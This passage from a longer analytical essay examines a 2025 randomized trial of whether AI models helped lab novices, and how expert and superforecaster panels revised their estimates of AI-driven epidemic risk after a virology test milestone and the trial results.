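| 16% | 0.4% |
| 27% | About one in a million |

A true rate of 10% is quite possible, but a rate of 27% is not. The 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from roughly 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better. Mid-2025 models appear to have fallen short of the 10-point gain assumed in the main scenario of Righetti's model, although that scenario involves science graduates making influenza over three months, whereas this trial lasted eight weeks.

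Because so few people finished everything, Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (the range with a 95% probability of containing the true figure, under the model) of 0.74 to 2.62. The model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. For the three core tasks together, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. The upper limit of the trial's main result is also 2.62, but this is a coincidence, since it comes from a different calculation.

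This analysis uses more of the data, but the researchers chose it after seeing that the main measure had too few successes to be useful. It also relies on the easier tasks, where successes were common, to estimate the effect on the harder ones. A forecaster could reasonably conclude from it that AI probably gave beginners a modest benefit in 2025, and that a fivefold benefit on a typical task was very unlikely.

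### Why AI did not help more

One explanation for the result is tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words. An AI model can describe how healthy cells look, but a beginner still has to recognize them. Consistent with this explanation, participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. The cell culture result fits less well, because specialists regard that task as heavily dependent on tacit knowledge, yet more than half the internet group succeeded at it and AI seems to have helped most there.

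Wrong advice was another obstacle. Joe Torres, one of the trial's two senior authors, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". The AI group requested its first materials for the cloning task sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to request the right ones.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, give a fuller account of these errors. They and a colleague, working for SecureBio and the research organization RAND, reviewed the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. The original analysis had found that 56 of the 60 people who requested materials for the cloning task requested the correct ones. Only 12 of those 56 (21%) finished the task, so lack of practical skill looked like the main barrier. The notebooks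 show that many of the 56 had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, so 41% of those with a workable plan succeeded.

The 41% may be too high for beginners in general, because the people who planned correctly were probably more able than the rest. Even so, about half of those who started the task followed a plan that could not have worked, and choosing the plan needed no laboratory skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. SecureBio also built the VCT, so it has some stake in the view that written knowledge matters in the laboratory, but the notebooks are direct evidence of what people did.

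Some participants may also have used the models poorly. Four in ten members of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models could interpret photographs of an experiment. Yet people who used AI more, or uploaded more images, were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. By contrast, in the computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues, beginners who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. In an eight-week laboratory task, a beginner who relies on a model also has to notice when it is wrong. The AI group seems to have learned this, as its belief that AI was helping fell between the second week and the eighth. Over the same period, the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

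Britain's AI Security Institute reached a more worrying conclusion in December 2025. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the institute found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus. It also found in internal studies that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with an LLM. These findings may be compatible with Active Site's, because writing a plan is only part of the work, and the success of some novices with AI does not show how many would have succeeded without it. Hong and colleagues cite the institute's report as an example of earlier laboratory research that was small, short or both.

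The conditions of the trial could bias its result in either direction. Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory and divided the work into separate tasks, so participants never had to obtain materials or complete one continuous project. But they could not study at home, and they had only eight weeks. Righetti, another of the trial's authors, argues in a post for the AI evaluation organization METR (2026) that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate how much AI can help people outside the trials. He adds that participants may be slow to learn to use AI effectively, and that other developers could take months to build tools that make a model more useful.

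### What forecasters predicted

Active Site told the Forecasting Research Institute about the trial in August 2025, the month it ended. Before the results were available, the institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of each group in the trial would complete all three core tasks. The survey also asked about epidemic risk.

| | Internet only | With AI | Ratio of the two |
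|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. All three groups expected AI to raise the success rate and overestimated how many people would finish.

The forecast for the internet group may not have been far wrong. With five successes among 76 people, a 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 3% to 14%, which includes the median forecast of 12%. For the AI group the interval is about 2% to 13%, so the superforecasters' 16% was somewhat too high and the overall 27% much too high. The virologists' forecasts of both rates were the least accurate, but they predicted the smallest relative benefit from AI, very close to the 1.32 that Hong and colleagues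 later estimated. They mainly misjudged how beginners would do, and may have based their forecasts on how routine the tasks seem to a trained person.

To compare individuals, Parry and colleagues scored each forecaster on 12 questions about the trial. They used the s-score, a rule for forecasts given as quantiles, which are values that the forecaster thinks the result has a given chance, such as 50% or 90%, of falling below. The usual rule penalizes a quantile in proportion to its distance from the result, and more heavily when the result falls on the side the forecaster called unlikely. Suppose one forecaster gives 8% as the midpoint for the AI group and is 90% sure that the rate will be below 20%. If the result is 5.2%, the penalty is 0.5 × 2.8 = 1.4 points for the midpoint and 0.1 × 14.8 = 1.5 for the upper limit. A forecaster who gave 27% and 60% would get penalties of 10.9 and 5.5. A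 narrow range therefore scores better than a wide one only when the result falls in or near it.

Parry and colleagues then looked at the best-scoring fifth, a cut-off they call arbitrary. This group contained ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. If all 77 participants had been equally good forecasters, the chance of having no virologists in the top 15 would have been about 1.5%, so the virologists' absence was probably not just bad luck.

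The order of the three groups is less certain. Parry and colleagues resampled their forecasters (bootstrapping) to see how much the medians depended on who took part. In more than 75% of the draws, the superforecasters had the lowest median for both groups of participants, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. Parry and colleagues call this order robust, which seems a little strong when it may not have held in up to a quarter of the draws. None of their four tests comparing either the virologists or the superforecasters with everyone else reached the usual threshold of significance. The lowest P value was 0.065, for the virologists' predictions about the AI group.

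The ranking also rests on a single trial. All 12 questions concerned that trial, in which beginners did badly, so anyone who tended to give low numbers would have scored well on most of them. Superforecasters usually start from how often things succeed in general, which would have helped them here whether or not they understood the laboratory work. Parry and colleagues accept that one noisy result cannot show that forecasting skill matters more than knowledge of the field.

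### Opposite errors on tests and in the laboratory

The first panel underestimated AI on the written virology test, and the forecasters in the second survey overestimated it in the laboratory.

The two surveys had different panels and took place about half a year apart, so part of the change may be a reaction to the first error. The trial directly tested whether a model with a high virology score would help beginners a great deal, and mid-2025 models did not. Expecting them to would have been natural in August 2025, when anyone who followed the subject knew of o3's score.

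Overestimating people could also explain both errors. Forecasters who overestimated how well virologists would do on the written test may also have overestimated how well beginners would do in the laboratory, as the trial's designers did. If so, the forecasters misjudged human performance at least as much as they misjudged AI.

The second error may have little to do with AI. Hong and colleagues point to a study of forecasts for 100 social science projects, which found that forecasters overestimated treatment effects on average. Correcting every forecast about AI in biology by the same amount, or even in the same direction, would be a mistake. Forecasters who raised their expectations because they had underestimated AI progress on the VCT would have made their laboratory predictions worse.

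### Predictions for a repeat of the trial

Three months after the first survey, the institute told the forecasters the trial's results and asked them to predict the outcome of a repeat with newer models. Most lowered their earlier predictions but still expected progress. For a repeat in 2026, the median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, with the middle half of the answers between 6% and 7.5%. For 2030, the median was 11%, with the middle half between 8% and 15%.

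These forecasts assume that AI will add about six percentage points in five years. They stay close to the 2025 result and give little weight to how fast models had improved on written tests. The later analysis of the notebooks, which came out about a year after the forecasters answered, suggests that the forecasts may be too low. If all 60 people in the AI group who started the cloning task had used a workable plan and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have passed instead of 12. If that had also doubled the number who completed all three tasks, the completion rate would have been about 10%, close to what the forecasters expected for 2030. Both assumptions are generous, but the rate might exceed the forecast if a model merely stopped giving wrong advice on one task.

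Active Site has said it is committed to repeating the trial. In a METR post, Righetti proposes running one about every six months, since AI companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, too little time for a trial of their own. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Righetti sees the shortage of people who can run such trials as a bigger obstacle than the money, because adding another model to a trial costs little once the participants are in place.

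Nobody appears to have published a repeat with newer models by December 2026, so the 7% forecast remains untested. In early November, Rodriguez and colleagues still described such trials as something for the future. A repeat of the same size would test the forecast only loosely, because a true rate of 7% could easily produce anywhere from one to ten successes among 77 people. A trial would need about 290 people in its AI group, nearly four times as many as in 2025, to have an 80% chance of telling a rate of 11% from one of 7%.

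## How risk estimates moved after the milestones and the trial

The Forecasting Research Institute told TIME in July 2025 that it planned to survey the first panel again, but it does not appear to have published a repeat survey by December 2026. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether those 46 experts raised their estimates from 0.3% towards 1.5% after AI matched the best virology team. The nearest evidence comes from a different group.

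Resurveying the first panel would be a clear test, despite the problem with medians. If every member moved to her own conditional forecast, the panel's new median would equal its old conditional median, 1.5%. The three invented forecasters A, B and C would go from 0.1%, 0.3% and 2% to 1.5%, 0.5% and 3%. Their median would rise fivefold, even though none of them raised her own estimate fivefold. The calculation works only if the same people answer both times and learn nothing else relevant in between.

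### A second panel's baseline, late 2025

The institute ran its second survey in August 2025 or later, at least a month after the virology milestone became public knowledge. Parry and colleagues report that the 77 forecasters' median risk estimate for 2028 was 0.3%. The first panel gave the same estimate before AI reached the milestone, and one five times as high on the assumption that AI would reach it.

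| | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
| When people answered | December 2024 to February 2025 | August 2025 or later, before the trial results came out |
| People behind the median | 46 experts | 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists |
| Outcome in 2028 | More than 100,000 deaths | At least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage |
| Other questions | Thirteen AI capability scenarios | The laboratory trial and imagined repeats of it |
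| Virology milestone | No published result | Reached |
| Median baseline | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The difference between the two panels' outcomes cannot have masked a rise in the risk estimates. Every epidemic that counted for the first panel also counts for the second, so anyone who answered both questions consistently would give the second an equal or higher probability. If a fifth of the second panel's 0.3% came from outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage but killed fewer than 100,000 people, its estimate for the first panel's outcome would be 0.24%, which is even further from 1.5%.

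The change of respondents is a more serious problem. The first panel's headline figures come from experts alone, but superforecasters make up 39% of the second sample, and Parry and colleagues do not report a separate baseline for each group. In principle, the experts' estimate could have risen to 1.5% while the superforecasters pulled the overall median down.

The published quartiles rule this out. The 75th percentile was 1%, so at most 19 of the 77 people gave a figure above 1%. Even if all 19 were experts, the other 28 of the 47 experts gave 1% or less, so the median expert did too. If superforecasters gave a proportional share of the high answers, only about 12 experts were above 1%. By contrast, at least half of the first panel's experts had put the risk at 1.5% or more if AI matched the virologists.

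The second group of experts may have been less worried about AI from the start. Parry and colleagues do not say whether anybody took part in both surveys. Some people on the second panel may be ones who would have given 0.1% in early 2025 and had since tripled their estimate. A median from one date cannot distinguish them from people whose estimates never changed.

The effect of the different questions on the panels' risk estimates is hard to judge. The first panel considered thirteen scenarios in which AI became better at biology, and the second answered questions about beginners in a laboratory. Most of the second panel expected AI to help those beginners a good deal, so the trial questions probably did not make the danger from AI seem smaller.

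Forecasters may also have copied the earlier figure, which would make the exact agreement between the two baselines less impressive. The institute had published its 0.3% in July 2025, and a forecaster unsure whether to answer 0.05% or 1% might well have settled on a number that a panel of specialists had already given. But anyone who took the 0.3% from the institute's summary or from TIME's article would also have seen the experts' 1.5% and the news that AI had met the condition, and would have had to accept the 0.3% while rejecting the 1.5%.

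One other forecast from the same months also did not change, although it is weak evidence. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* reports a crowd estimate of the chance that human bioengineering will cause a high-consequence biological event before 2030. The estimate was 7% on 29 June 2025 and still 7% about five months later. That is roughly 1.6% a year, but the question also counts epidemics among animals and plants. The record starts two months after the virology result came out, so it could not have captured an immediate reaction. The institute published its fivefold figure during the period covered, and the estimate did not move by a whole percentage point.

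### The resurvey after the trial

Three months after the second panel's first round, so in November 2025 at the earliest, the institute told the forecasters the trial's results, showed them one another's predictions and asked the same questions again. Of the 77, 65 replied. In the trial, AI had helped the beginners much less than most of the forecasters had predicted.

| | Lowered their estimate | Kept it | Raised it | Median before | Median after |
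|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All who answered twice (65) | 26 | 30 | 9 | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Most accurate on the trial (15) | 6 | 8 | 1 | 0.18% | 0.10% |
| The rest (50) | 20 | 22 | 8 | – | – |

The last row is a subtraction, which works because all 15 of the most accurate forecasters answered the second time.

Among the 35 people who changed their estimates, almost three times as many lowered them as raised them. If each had been equally likely to raise or lower their estimate, a split at least this uneven would happen about 0.6% of the time. The largest group, however, left their estimates unchanged.

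The size of the change is much less certain. If 0.3% and 0.2% are rounded figures, the fall could be as small as 0.26% to 0.24% or as large as 0.34% to 0.16%. The first-round median is also reported inconsistently. Parry and colleagues give it in the main text as 0.3% for all 77 participants, but note in a footnote that one of their charts shows 0.2% and that the 0.3% in the before-and-after comparison is for the 65 who returned. A true value near 0.25% for the full sample would explain why it appears as 0.3% in one place and 0.2% in another.

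The only sound comparison uses the 65 people surveyed at both dates. Comparing the resurvey's 0.2% with a first-round figure for all 77 would mix the effect of the news with the effect of twelve people leaving, which may be as large as the effect of the trial.

#### The most accurate forecasters

Parry and colleagues report separately on the 15 people who had predicted the trial best. Their median before the results was 0.18%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, a seventyfold range that overlaps almost completely with the full sample's 0.005% to 1%. Accurately predicting how beginners would do in a laboratory evidently did not lead people to agree about the risk of epidemics. Parry and colleagues call the differences between accurate and less accurate forecasters small.

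The lower median may also be weak evidence of insight into epidemics, because people whose habit of giving low numbers improved their scores would also tend to give low numbers for an epidemic.

The accurate forecasters' median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%, which looks steeper than the full group's fall, but one person could have caused it. The median of 15 answers is the eighth in order of size, so if the seventh was 0.10% and the person at 0.18% moved below it, the median would drop to 0.10%. The number of people who lowered their estimates is more informative, and that share was 40% among both the accurate forecasters and the rest.

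This is a little surprising, because people who had predicted the trial well should have had less reason to change their estimates. Many of them may still have overestimated the benefit of AI, since most were superforecasters, whose median forecast was also too high. Some forecasters in both groups may also have lowered their estimates after seeing other people's forecasts.

#### A narrower range

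The forecasters' estimates of epidemic risk were noticeably closer together in the second round, which Parry and colleagues attribute to the trial result and to people seeing one another's predictions. The survey cannot separate the two effects because every forecaster received both. The closer agreement is a reason for more confidence in the median only to the extent that it came from shared evidence, rather than from forecasters moving towards other people's numbers.

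In the 2022 tournament, participants also saw one another's forecasts and argued about them for months, yet experts and superforecasters barely converged. That makes it more likely that the trial result contributed to the convergence here. However, the tournament's sharpest disagreements were about extinction by 2100, and no trial could have supplied evidence about that.

Only nine people raised their estimates, so not many of the lowest estimates can have gone up. The range probably narrowed mostly because people with high estimates lowered them, and perhaps also because some people with extreme views dropped out. A forecaster who had said one in 20,000 had little reason to change that estimate after a trial in which AI did not help.

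#### Skill in the laboratory and risk in the world

The forecasters also estimated how many novices could complete a virus rescue, which means producing living virus from its genetic material. After the trial, they cut these estimates much more than their estimates of epidemic risk. Most had said that success on the trial's tasks would correlate closely with success at making influenza, so the result was direct evidence about whether novices could make a virus, but the link between making influenza and an epidemic was weaker.

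This pattern makes sense because the total includes accidents and attacks by governments, which do not depend on what beginners can do.

### Estimates for imagined trials

Parry and colleagues also asked how high the forecasters would put the risk if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, with the same design and number of participants but newer models, and got a particular result. The medians below are again for the risk in 2028.

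| Share of the AI group completing the core tasks | Median risk | Multiple of the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | 1 |
| 25% (with 5% in the internet group) | 0.7% | 2.3 |
| 50% | 1.3% | 4.3 |

The estimates rose with the success rate in every group of forecasters, but a fivefold increase in successful beginners only about doubled the estimated risk. The three medians lie close to a straight line, with each additional percentage point of success adding about 0.02 percentage points of risk. Extending the line to zero successes gives a risk of 0.2%. This suggests that about two-thirds of the 0.3% would remain even if no beginner could do the work, and would have to come from accidents, governments and trained people.

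Righetti's model gives beginners a much larger role than the forecasters do. In its main scenario, a ten-point gain in science graduates' success at making influenza adds about 0.9 percentage points to the yearly risk. The forecasters' line gives about 0.2 points for a ten-point gain in the trial. Part of the gap comes from scope, because Righetti counted smaller epidemics, assumed that AI would also make more people willing to attack, and considered influenza rather than the easier virus used in the trial. But the forecasters also put less weight on beginners' skill, which makes it less surprising that the disappointing trial changed their estimates so little.

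#### Agreement with the first panel

The first panel had considered a similar case, in which AI enabled half of all non-experts to make living influenza virus. Its median expert put the risk at 1.25%, almost the same as the second panel's 1.3% for a trial in which half of the AI group succeeded. The baseline was 0.3% in both surveys, so each panel estimated a rise of slightly more than fourfold.

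Making influenza virus is harder than passing the trial's separate tasks, so the first panel's scenario was more alarming and by itself should have produced a higher estimate. The second panel forecast a broader outcome, which should have raised its estimate, and most of its members regarded the trial as a good guide to influenza anyway. The 0.05-point difference between the two medians is not meaningful.

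The agreement partly addresses the concern that the two panels had different respondents. If the second panel had been less worried about AI and biology in general, it should also have given a lower estimate for a large laboratory effect, but its estimate was the same. The panels also gave the same baseline and differed only on the virology test. The first panel said a high score would multiply the risk by five, while the second, answering after AI had reached that score, gave a figure no higher than the first panel's baseline. Copying could again explain some of the agreement, since the 1.25% figure was also public by then.

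#### Whether the baseline fits the imagined results

The law of total probability applies to the imagined trials too. The baseline estimate of 0.3% equals the estimate for a repeat in which only 5% succeed, and the estimate is higher for every better result. A single forecaster who gave these answers would therefore have to be nearly sure that newer models would do no better than 5%. If she gave a 25% chance to the 25% result and a 75% chance to the 5% result, her baseline should be 0.4%.

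Before the results came out, the forecasters' median prediction for the AI group's success rate in 2025 was 27%, and they expected later models to do better. Someone who expected a success rate of about 25% in 2026 should have given a baseline risk of around 0.7%, more than twice the median forecaster's baseline. The medians for the imagined trials appear to come from the first round, because the footnote on the two samples links the chart to all 77 people. If they come from the resurvey, the mismatch is smaller but still there. In the resurvey, the forecasters expected a 7% success rate in 2026, which corresponds to a risk of about 0.34% on the straight line, but their baseline was 0.2%.

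The different medians may come from different people, in which case no individual need be inconsistent. Or many forecasters may have set a baseline without considering what they expected AI to do, then treated "no large benefit" as the normal case and raised their estimates from there. Their baseline would then be too low by their own standards, and the 0.3% of late 2025 would understate the risk they saw in the AI models they expected.

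### No published answers for individuals

The second survey collected nearly all the data needed for a strict test of how forecasters update. Active Site had wanted the forecasters to record in advance how different trial results would change their estimates of epidemic risk, so that their later answers could be compared with those predictions. The same people then learned a real result and answered again.

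Parry and colleagues have published medians, quartiles and the numbers of people who raised and lowered their estimates, but not individual answers or how far each person's new estimate was from the one she had given for a result like the real one. The counts don't show whether people updated as they had said they would. A forecaster who had said that a poor result would halve her estimate, but then left it unchanged, would be counted among the 30 who did not move, along with one who had correctly said that the trial would make no difference to hers.

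At least some of the 30 probably fall into the first category. Every group gave higher risk estimates for better trial results, and most people had expected a much better result than the one they got, so their own answers implied that their risk estimates should fall. People who had given a very low baseline are an exception, because halving an estimate of 0.005% changes it too little to be worth entering. The estimates moved less than the experiments on supposing and learning would suggest, since people in those experiments tended to react more strongly to real news than to imagined news.

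The imagined trials are an imperfect standard for judging the response to the actual one. They were repeats set in 2026, and a 5% success rate with newer models would be more reassuring than the same rate with 2025 models. A forecaster who estimated the risk at 0.3% in that scenario should therefore have given 0.3% or slightly more after the actual trial. The median among those who answered twice was 0.2%. Rounding could explain a gap this small, and the forecasters had also seen one another's predictions, which the imagined scenarios did not include.

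The institute could settle much of this by publishing each forecaster's answers anonymously, so that readers could compare individuals' second estimates with their earlier ones. That would not be enough for the virology milestone, because the second panel first answered after AI had met it, and only the first panel's members made forecasts beforehand.

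## Possible reasons the estimates did not rise

Six explanations could account for the estimate being 0.3% rather than the 1.5% that the first panel's answers implied. More than one could be true, and a few extra questions in the next survey would test most of them.

### Safeguards that came with the milestone

The second panel answered in August 2025 or later, after Anthropic and OpenAI had put stricter protections on some of their newest models. The first panel had considered the test result by itself. Its experts also expected two sets of safeguards to remove about nine-tenths of the added risk in the influenza scenario. If the mid-2025 safeguards had cut the rise from the virology milestone by the same proportion, the 1.5% estimate would have fallen to about 0.43%, which would be indistinguishable from 0.3% in a survey where answers differed so widely.

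The experts had in mind a much stronger set of measures, though, with closed weights and a legal duty to screen DNA orders. In the summer of 2025 a few companies had improved their filters, but others were publishing their models' weights, and the law did not yet require screening. If the measures then in force removed half of the added risk, the estimate would still be 0.9%, three times the baseline.

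Safeguards give a forecaster reason to go below her conditional forecast only if they are stronger than she expected. An expert who assumed in January 2025 that companies would add filters once their models became good at virology had already allowed for those filters when she answered 1.5%.

Researchers could test whether safeguards explain the gap by asking the same people to estimate the risk with today's safeguards and with none. If they do, the estimate without safeguards should be close to 1.5%. In that case, estimates should also have risen as downloadable models overtook virologists, because a company's filters cannot restrain a model that runs on the user's own computer. The other explanations give forecasters no special reason to react to downloadable models.

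### A test score that counts for less than expected

Before the milestone, some researchers already doubted that a chatbot's knowledge of biology adds much to the danger. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) argued for this view in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, published in December 2024, the month the first panel began to answer. Peppin worked at the research arm of Cohere, which develops language models, and may therefore have had an interest in the conclusion. The co-authors included academics from Stanford and MIT.

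An attack can be described as a chain of steps in which someone forms a plan, obtains a pathogen's genetic data, turns the data into a live organism, grows and tests it, and releases it. Language models mostly supply information, which matters early in the chain, while the later steps need equipment, materials and hands-on experience.

If every step of an attack has to succeed, the chance of overall success is the product of the chances for each step. Improving one step can therefore multiply the overall chance by at most one over that step's current chance. AI could raise the risk fivefold by improving one step only if people now fail at that step at least four times in five. Righetti's model has such a step, because he estimates that only 1% of science graduates could make a virus. But the panel's baseline also includes accidents and attacks by governments, where there may be no step that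 AI could improve so much.

The experiments available to Peppin and colleagues were small. In an early one, students got worrying advice from chatbots, but there was no comparison group limited to the internet. RAND's study of 45 people and OpenAI's study of 100 both had one, and neither found a statistically significant benefit from a language model. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 without enough detail to show whether chance could explain it. Peppin and colleagues concluded that the models of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk beyond what the internet allowed. The evidence did not justify so firm a conclusion, because studies of this size can easily miss a moderate benefit.

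The review now looks out of date on written tasks, because o3 and even beginners with AI have since outscored the average virologist. It has held up better on the gap between advice and laboratory work. According to the review, nobody at the time had studied the link between information from a language model and the later steps. When Active Site studied that link in 2025, beginners with AI were no more likely than those without it to finish the core tasks.

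The timing weakens this explanation, however. The second panel gave its 0.3% estimate before hearing the trial's results, when most of its members expected AI to help beginners a good deal. They would probably not have expected this if they thought high test scores meant nothing in a laboratory. A loss of confidence in the test fits the later fall to 0.2% better than it explains why the estimate did not rise earlier.

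A more persuasive version of this explanation is that an expert who answered 1.5% may have pictured a far more powerful system than o3. She could then reasonably have decided in 2025 that the situation she had imagined had not arrived. Researchers could check by asking forecasters how many beginners would succeed in a laboratory with help from an AI that had matched the top team on the test. If their answers have fallen since early 2025, the test has become a weaker sign of how much AI helps beginners in the laboratory. Estimates should then respond strongly to laboratory results and hardly at all to further gains on written tests.

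### Different people and different questions

The panels might have differed. Superforecasters made up 39% of the second sample, and those in the first survey had raised their estimates less than the experts. The institute described the two groups' results as similar, but on the virology question the superforecasters' median rose only from 0.38% to 0.7%, while the experts' rose fivefold. A difference between panels could explain only part of why the estimates did not rise, because even a second panel consisting entirely of such superforecasters should have answered about 0.7% once AI had reached the milestone.

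Luck in choosing the experts is an unlikely cause. About 12 of the second panel's 47 experts probably put the risk above 1%. If half the people in the pool they were drawn from held that view, the chance of finding so few would be less than one in 1,000. Even if all 19 of the panel's possible high answers came from experts, the chance of finding so few would be only about 12%.

The remaining possible explanations are that the institute drew its second panel from a less worried population of experts, or that the questions put people in a different frame of mind. Members of the first panel gave a baseline and then considered a series of alarming scenarios, so they would have found it hard not to think about AI. A member of the second panel who answered the epidemic question with historical outbreaks in mind might have given AI little thought. However, the panels agreed closely about the danger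 if AI helped half of beginners in the laboratory, so any difference between them must concern the virology test more than AI in general.

An easier but less thorough check than resurveying the original experts would be to ask the second panel the first panel's virology question, but have its members suppose that AI had failed to match the team. If they also put the risk in that case at about 0.3%, the milestone never mattered much to them, regardless of how much it mattered to the first panel.

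### Forecasters who had not heard, or did not believe it

The estimates may not have risen because some forecasters did not know about o3's result. Parry and colleagues do not say whether they told the forecasters about it or asked if the forecasters knew of it. The result had been public since April 2025, but virologists who helped build the test had said they did not use language models in their work. People who don't use a tool may not follow its test scores.

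Others may have heard the news and doubted it, since the institute's summary gave few details of the comparison with the five teams.

Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence shows how much doubt this explanation requires. If a forecaster with the first panel's two figures had given the milestone a 10% chance, and now thinks it as likely as not that AI has reached it, her estimate should rise to about 0.83%. To stay at 0.3%, she must still put the chance at 10%, so doubt about the details of the comparison would not be enough.

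The median could still stay at 0.3% if a bare majority of the panel was in that position. That would be 39 of the 77 people, which is possible but seems high for a group that included 30 biosecurity experts answering a survey about AI and biology.

Forecasters' ignorance of the result is the easiest explanation to test. Researchers could ask each forecaster whether AI has matched the best of five virology teams, then compare the risk estimates of those who say yes and no. A better design would tell a randomly chosen half of the panel about the result before asking about epidemics. If ignorance explains the gap, the informed half should give a clearly higher estimate. If they also say 0.3%, researchers should examine how useful the test is as a measure of risk.

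### Imagined evidence and received evidence

The first panel estimated the risk for a hypothetical milestone, while the second did so after the milestone had been reached, and people may judge the two situations differently. Aina and colleagues studied this difference with 450 people in Britain, in three groups of 150. In each of ten rounds, a computer picked one of two bags with equal probability and drew a ball from it. Participants knew how many blue and orange balls each bag held, and estimated the chance that the computer had picked a particular bag. One group saw the ball before estimating. Another estimated the chance supposing the ball turned out to be a given colour. The third gave estimates for both colours, side by side, before seeing the ball.

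| Group | Average distance from the correct answer | Strength of reaction (1 is correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the ball | 7.2 points | 0.76 |
| Imagined one colour | 11.2 points | 0.63 |
| Imagined both colours | 9.6 points | 0.70 |

The right-hand column gives an exponent. If a blue ball should multiply the odds on a bag by 4, someone with an exponent of 0.76 multiplies them by 4 to the power of 0.76, or about 2.9. Starting from an even chance, she ends at 74% instead of 80%. With an exponent of 0.63, she ends at about 71%. The difference between 0.76 and 0.63 was statistically significant, but the difference between 0.76 and 0.70 was not.

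Comparing both colours removed the extra error when they were equally strong evidence, but did not help when one was stronger than the other. Reaching the virology milestone is also stronger evidence than missing it. For the forecaster who gave the milestone a 10% chance, reaching it multiplies the odds of an epidemic by about 5, while missing it divides them by only about 1.8.

These results make it harder to explain why the estimates did not rise, because they suggest that the real milestone should have raised the median expert's estimate above 1.5%. If her fivefold increase came from an exponent of 0.63, the evidence was worth a factor of about 13 by her own assessment. With the exponent of people who saw the ball, she would raise her odds sevenfold, to a risk of about 2.1%. With the exponent of people who imagined both colours, she would reach about 1.7%. These figures are only rough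 illustrations because, unlike the expert, the participants started from even odds and knew exactly how strong the evidence was. Aina and colleagues also acknowledge that their abstract task may have made the imagined cases harder to picture.

The election experiment by Zhao and colleagues had a similar result. Students who had learned the result in one state gave an average probability of 72% to a result in the next state that turned out to match, and 50% when the results differed. Students who only supposed the first result gave 55% and 48%, so supposing it barely affected their estimates. The researchers suggest "a deficit of imagination" as an explanation.

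Intuition does not reliably predict this effect. Before the bag experiment, Aina and colleagues asked 38 academic economists how imagining both colours would affect accuracy. Fourteen expected more accurate answers, 23 expected no difference, and only one expected the loss of accuracy that occurred.

The second panel reacted weakly to real news about the laboratory trial, which does not match the experiments. One reason may be that participants in the experiments received their evidence moments before someone asked for an answer. The second panel's forecasters had learned of o3's score weeks or months earlier, if at all, and may never have worked out its consequences. The institute, by contrast, had described the milestone to the first panel and immediately asked for a new estimate. On this account, people were reacting to the prompt, which would explain why an imaginary event had more effect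 than a real one.

An experiment with specialists could test whether imagination or attention explains why the estimates did not rise. Before a new test result is published, researchers would ask one group to estimate the risk supposing that result. They would tell a second group about the result and ask for estimates immediately, and ask a third group several months later without mentioning it. If attention is the problem, the second group's estimates should change most and the third group's should hardly change.

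### Round answers to small probabilities

Few people have a feel for the difference between 0.3% and 1.5%. Both mean "very unlikely", and a forecaster who thinks in such categories may give the same number before and after seeing evidence that ought to change it. After the laboratory trial, 30 of the 65 people who answered twice did not change their estimates.

Forecasting tournaments do little to teach people to tell small probabilities apart. Zhao and colleagues scored their students with the quadratic penalty, a standard measure that squares the gap between the forecast and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not). Always answering 50% earns a penalty of 0.25. If the true risk is 1.5%, a forecaster who says 0.3% gets an average penalty only 0.00014 larger than one who says 1.5%. She could answer hundreds of such questions without learning from her score that her forecasts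 were five times too low. A good tournament record is therefore weak evidence of skill at estimating small risks.

But rounding alone cannot hide a fivefold rise. If a forecaster uses only 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 3%, an increase from 0.3% to 0.4% would disappear, but an increase from 0.3% to 1.5% would move her answer to 1%. Members of the second panel also used finer figures than these, since a quarter of them answered 0.005% or less. And the estimates that Parry and colleagues collected for imagined trials rose with the success rate, so the forecasters could evidently express a doubling or a quadrupling when they saw the cases together.

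Coarse answers are more likely to matter when combined with another cause. If doubts about the test or confidence in safeguards had already cut the implied rise to 1.3-fold, rounding could remove the rest. The effect should be weaker in surveys that ask for odds, such as one in 300, or ask whether an epidemic is more or less likely than an event of known frequency. The institute's experiment on odds and percentages did not show which format makes forecasts more responsive to evidence. In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute said it planned to work on better methods for low-probability forecasts.

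Researchers could ask forecasters for the same risk over one year and over ten. A small, constant yearly risk grows about tenfold over a decade, so people who give nearly the same figure for both, without expecting the risk to fall, are reporting a general impression that the event is unlikely, which new evidence will not change much. Researchers could then see whether people whose two figures are consistent also change their estimates more in response to AI milestones.

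### Whether 1.5% was too high or 0.3% is too low

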